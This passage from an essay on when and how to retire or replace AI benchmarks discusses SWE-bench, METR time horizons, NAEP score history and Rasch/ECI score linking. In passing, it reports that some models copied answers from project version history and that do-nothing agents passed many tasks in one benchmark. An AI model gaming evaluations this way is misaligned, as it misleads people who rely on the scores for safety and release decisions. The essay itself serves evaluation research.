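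The audit criterion requires more than a gap between two measures. METR found that maintainers' acceptance of AI-written patches rose more slowly than scores on SWE-bench Verified, but chance could explain the difference. By this criterion, the study was a reason to collect more data but not yet to retire the benchmark.

Harm is a reason to retire a benchmark only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. If an accurate score leads to a harmful decision, retiring the benchmark is the wrong remedy.

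Stricter thresholds make sense where more depends on the score. For chance-corrected agreement between the people or models that grade a benchmark, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory research and 0.80 when the score decides whether a company may release a model.

### Repair, narrow, replace or archive

Repair is the easiest response and suits a benchmark whose faults are confined to identifiable items. It also changes what a score means. When OpenAI removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024, GPT-4o's score doubled although the model had not changed. A repaired benchmark therefore needs a new version number, and its owner should recalculate old scores.

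*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends that developers publish each model's result on every item. Anyone can then easily drop the faulty items and recalculate scores without rerunning old models, which may no longer be available. To show that such releases are practical, the researchers built a public collection of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 benchmark items.

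Narrowing the permitted use is better when the scores still support some conclusions. The American Medical Association did this with BMI, and METR did it in May 2026 when it warned readers not to rely on time horizons above 16 hours. San Joaquin and colleagues' proposal also allows for it, because they want a separate list of deprecated benchmarks for each context. A benchmark could be on the list for safety decisions but remain acceptable for comparing small models.

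A benchmark needs replacing when faults run through the whole test, or when it has become too easy and people still have to make the decision it informed. If nobody has to make that decision any more, it can stay in the historical record. MNIST belongs there, because reading clean handwritten digits is a solved problem. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation of a valid test can be good news, because it can mean that models have mastered the task.

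An archived test may become useful again. Koretz and his colleagues gave pupils a test that their school district had dropped four years earlier, which let them show that the district's scores were inflated. The same method would work for AI if the archived items had stayed private, since developers could not have trained on them.

### A false fall in reading scores

Replacing or revising a test can make ability appear to change when it hasn't. The best-known example comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal test that researchers used to check Texas's results. In the 1986 results, American 17-year-olds' reading ability seemed to have fallen steeply in two years. Scores had also dropped for 9-year-olds but had barely changed for 13-year-olds. Nothing had happened in schools that could plausibly explain this.

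The pupils had answered many of the same reading questions as in 1984, but the organisers had changed the order of the questions, the other subjects in the booklet, the time limits and the way pupils marked their answers. In 1988 they tested the effect of these changes by giving the 1984 version to one random sample of pupils and the 1986 version to another. Pupils did worse on the 1986 version, and the difference accounted for much of the supposed decline. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick concluded in their report on the investigation, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), that a test used to measure change should be kept the same.

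NAEP's organisers could not follow that advice forever, because the older material went out of date. They kept a separate test for long-term trends and changed it as little as possible. When they modernised it in 2004, they gave the old and new versions to different random samples in the same year to measure the effect of the change.

In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks and the software that runs them for version 1.1 of its time horizon measure. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences were within the margins of error, and METR attributed most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and to random variation.

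### Linking an old test to a new one

Testers can connect two tests by giving both to the same people, or the same models. The simplest method uses a formula from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, published in 1960:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here p is the chance of answering an item correctly. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. Ability and difficulty are both in units called logits, and ln(p / (1 − p)) converts a score to logits. A score of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1.0 and 90% is about 2.2.

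Suppose that a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on its replacement, and that the items within each benchmark are about equally hard. The model's ability is the same on both, so the new benchmark must be 2.2 logits harder. A later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, or 1.0 logit. On the old one it would score 1.0 + 2.2 = 3.2 logits, or about 96%. A forecaster can then plot both models on one trend line.

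Testers can link the two benchmarks using a single model that has taken both, but they need a second model to check that the link is right. If the second model scored 80% on the old benchmark, the formula predicts 31% on the new one. A score of 45% instead would suggest that the benchmarks measure different abilities or that one of them has a fault.

Faulty items in the old benchmark distort the link between its scores and those on the new one. If 4% of the old items are impossible, a score of 90% means the model solved 93.75% of the solvable items, which is 2.7 logits. The new benchmark is then 2.7 logits harder, and the later model would score about 94% on the old benchmark instead of 96%.

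Links also become less precise as scores on the old test approach its ceiling. With 500 items, the standard error rises from 0.15 logits at a score of 90% to 0.32 at 98%. Testers should therefore link two benchmarks while scores on the old one are still well below the ceiling, rather than wait until they have to abandon it.

### How the ECI links many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this idea to dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it:

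score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Rasch's formula. The extra term a describes how quickly scores rise with capability. It is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks, because a model's capability must increase a lot to raise its score from 20% to 80%.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores connect their benchmarks. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since it would do little to connect the benchmarks.

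The formula leaves the zero point and the size of a unit undetermined, so Ho and colleagues fixed both with one benchmark. Epoch AI's published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error for either. Scores far below these two are less certain. Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, scores 85 with an interval from 33 to 100, so the index gives little information about how much weaker it was than a model at 90.

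The method assumes that one number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. Claude models, for example, do better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicts and worse on a test of identifying places from pictures. Still, the capability scores predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks resemble one another, which is another reason to expect a single number to rank models well.

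Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't remove their faults. If the tasks in most of them are unrealistic or come mainly from mathematics and reasoning, the index will have the same bias. The method also uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual items, so splitting one benchmark in two would double its influence.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when all models sped up. But in simulations with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommended using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. Epoch AI now reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 and cites a similar change in METR's time horizons as support. That is the kind of corroboration Ho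 and colleagues asked for, though the change in time horizons was smaller, at 40%, and came six months later.

### Conditions for a successor

San Joaquin and colleagues ask benchmark developers to number their versions, name a contact person and plan for retirement from the start. We propose a stricter rule. Nobody should recommend a replacement benchmark until it has been audited, and the recommendation should include an overlap period, a named owner and a review date.

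An example from San Joaquin and colleagues illustrates the need for an audit. They wrote a fictional deprecation report as a model, in which they advised users to switch from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified by November 2025. Three months after that date, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of its faults.

A first audit can be small. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. If engineers had checked 50 random tasks before OpenAI recommended the benchmark, they would have expected to find about 15 broken ones, implying a rate between roughly 17% and 43%. That range is wide, but even its low end is enough to withhold a recommendation. A random sample would also have covered tasks that looked sound, whereas OpenAI's later audit examined only the 286 tasks that its software had flagged and could have missed faults in the other 445.

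Some checks take very little effort. Caban cites a study in which AI agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Running such an agent before release would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

During the overlap period, developers would report scores on both benchmarks. Linking the two benchmarks this way conflicts with common advice to make new ones as hard as possible. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a benchmark dead if the top model scores 80% at that point. A hard test lasts longer, but a model that solves five tasks out of 500 provides almost no information for the link. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with their data, and think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

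One solution is to include tasks with a wide range of difficulty. Another is to continue the overlap until at least five models have scored between 20% and 80% on both benchmarks. If the new benchmark is 2.2 logits harder, these would be models that score between about 69% and 80% on the old one. The benchmark's owner therefore has to introduce the replacement before scores on the old benchmark pass 80%.

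The owner would investigate reported faults, publish corrections and decide when a criterion has been met. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that a public body such as a safety institute could take over the decision if a university group runs out of money for this work. The owner should review the benchmark after every major model release, and at least every six months. A yearly review would be too slow, given how many recent benchmarks are already saturated.

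### When the criteria would have raised a flag

SWE-bench Pro would have met one criterion for retirement or replacement on the day OpenAI recommended it in February 2026. OpenAI had not yet reviewed whether the tasks were fair, and that review was essential to justify using the scores to compare leading models and inform safety decisions.

The next warning sign would have been the best score nearing the ceiling set by the broken tasks. The July audit implies that a model solving only the sound tasks would score between 66% and 73%. If the best score rose steadily from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, it came within five points of that ceiling after five or six months. But the ceiling was unknown then, because nobody had counted the broken tasks. An audit in February would have let OpenAI act two or three months before scores reached 80%.

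Retiring the benchmark only once its scores stopped separating models would have taken longer. The three Anthropic models that scored within two points of each other appeared in September, two months after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By June there was also evidence that answers were exposed, since some models had copied fixes from the projects' version history. That fault alone would have called for repair rather than retirement, because testers can hide the history.

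METR itself published weaknesses in its time horizon measure. When version 1.1 appeared on 29 January 2026, people had completed only five of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR had estimated the lengths of the rest. The separation criterion would have flagged the measure 22 days later, on 20 February, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After a correction in March, the model's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 16 months of progress at the doubling time METR had measured since 2023. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise, but Cotra considered the test nearly saturated and found it hard to tell models at that level apart.

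METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, 11 weeks after the first flag, and released a larger set of tasks on 20 November. For the 28 weeks in between, it had no reliable public measure of the longest horizons. METR was right to narrow the permitted use while the replacement was unfinished, though an earlier warning would have been better.

Version 1.1 also shows how measuring the same models on old and new tasks can reveal the effect of changing the tasks. METR measured 14 of its 33 models again with the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. The change of tasks alone makes the forecast date for a target five doublings away 170 days earlier.

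The overlap was incomplete because METR did not run its three oldest models on the new tasks. It combined the old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. Anyone linking the November tasks to version 1.1 will face the same choices. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with each new set of time horizons, so that readers can check whether tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI.

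### Objections

Forecasters use benchmarks mainly for their trend lines, which break when a benchmark is retired. Linking scores on the old benchmark to scores on its replacement can repair some of the damage, but only for models similar to those tested on both. Where no good link exists, it is better to show a gap in the chart. The NAEP results for 1984 and 1986 were shown as an unbroken line, which led people to look for a decline in reading that had mostly not happened.

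New tests are also expensive. Developers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, replacing all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro would take over 29,000 hours, while replacing only the 249 that engineers judged broken would take about 10,000. Item-level results make partial replacement possible by showing which items are no longer informative. AI is also reducing the cost of audits. OpenAI found that its AI-assisted review was more conservative than its engineers but identified the same main kinds of fault. The savings are smaller for tests like METR's, which depend on paying skilled people to complete long tasks.

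The most serious objection is that companies could use the criteria to drop tests they dislike. Every benchmark has some faulty items, so a company could always find an excuse to drop one. Companies are equally tempted to keep a benchmark on which their own models lead. Replacing a test can also change the ranking even when nobody intends it to. For example, OpenAI's coding agent overtook Anthropic's when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro.

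Setting the thresholds before the scores are known would limit both temptations. So would publishing the evidence for each decision and requiring companies to report scores on both the old and new benchmarks throughout the overlap. Outside bodies could also make the decision. They can make mistakes too, but they have no models of their own in the ranking. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of deprecated safety benchmarks, with an appeals process and a deadline for companies to update their documents.

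If a company retires a test that has triggered safeguards, those safeguards should stay in place until new evidence shows they are unnecessary. Otherwise the company could remove its own safeguards by finding enough faults in the test.
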